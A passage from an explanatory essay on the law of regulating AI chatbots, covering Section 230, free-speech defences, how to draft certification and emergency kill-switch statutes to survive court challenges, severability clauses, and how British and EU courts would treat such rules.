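Section 230 probably doesn't protect most chatbot replies, because a chatbot usually composes them itself. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover AI-generated text. A company has a better argument for protection when its chatbot quotes a web page word for word. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges, including those under the GUARD Act. It is mainly an obstacle to private lawsuits and state penalties.

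Companies would struggle to combine this defence with a free-speech claim. If a chatbot's reply is the company's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it but Section 230 does not. In 2024 the Third Circuit appeals court used similar reasoning against TikTok, whose algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of a choking "challenge" before she died attempting it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's lawsuit. A company could avoid the contradiction by relying instead on its users' right to receive information.

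### Drafting for the courtroom

A state that wants certification before release should borrow the safeguards in *Freedman*. The evaluator might have 30 days, after which the company could release the chatbot unless the state persuaded a judge to stop it. This deadline would sometimes let an unsafe chatbot through because an evaluator was slow, so the state would have to pay for enough evaluators. The tests should cover a short list of specific dangers, such as giving a child instructions for suicide. Legislators should also collect evidence that such replies hurt people, including experiments where they exist, because *Brown* suggests that correlations won't satisfy a court.

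The safest kill-switch law would have separate procedures for emergencies and for all other cases. If the danger is continuing or imminent, the Secretary could issue an order immediately and give the company the unclassified evidence within a day. In every other case, the company would see the evidence before any order was issued and have perhaps 72 hours to reply. Requiring a judge to review any emergency order within a week would also make a 200-day wait less likely.

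Every statute should include a severability clause, which provides that the rest of a law stays in force if a court strikes down one part. Without one, a successful challenge to a broad duty to prevent emotional harm could also invalidate the rules on audits and incident reports. Separating content rules from design rules in the text would make it easier for a judge to remove only the faulty part.

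### Britain and the European Union

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. If an Act conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, they can declare it incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. The convention also allows restrictions on speech that are proportionate to a legitimate aim such as protecting health. Baroness Kidron's broad chatbot offences would therefore have been more likely to survive a challenge in British courts than in American ones. Britain is more cautious about shutdowns in one respect, since Ofcom must normally get a court order before it can have an online service blocked.

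The EU's Court of Justice can annul EU laws, and in 2014 it struck down a directive that required telephone companies to keep records of everyone's calls. The court also considers whether a measure is proportionate, and it has no rule that almost automatically forbids restricting speech because of its content. Before the European Commission restricts a general-purpose model under the AI Act, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.
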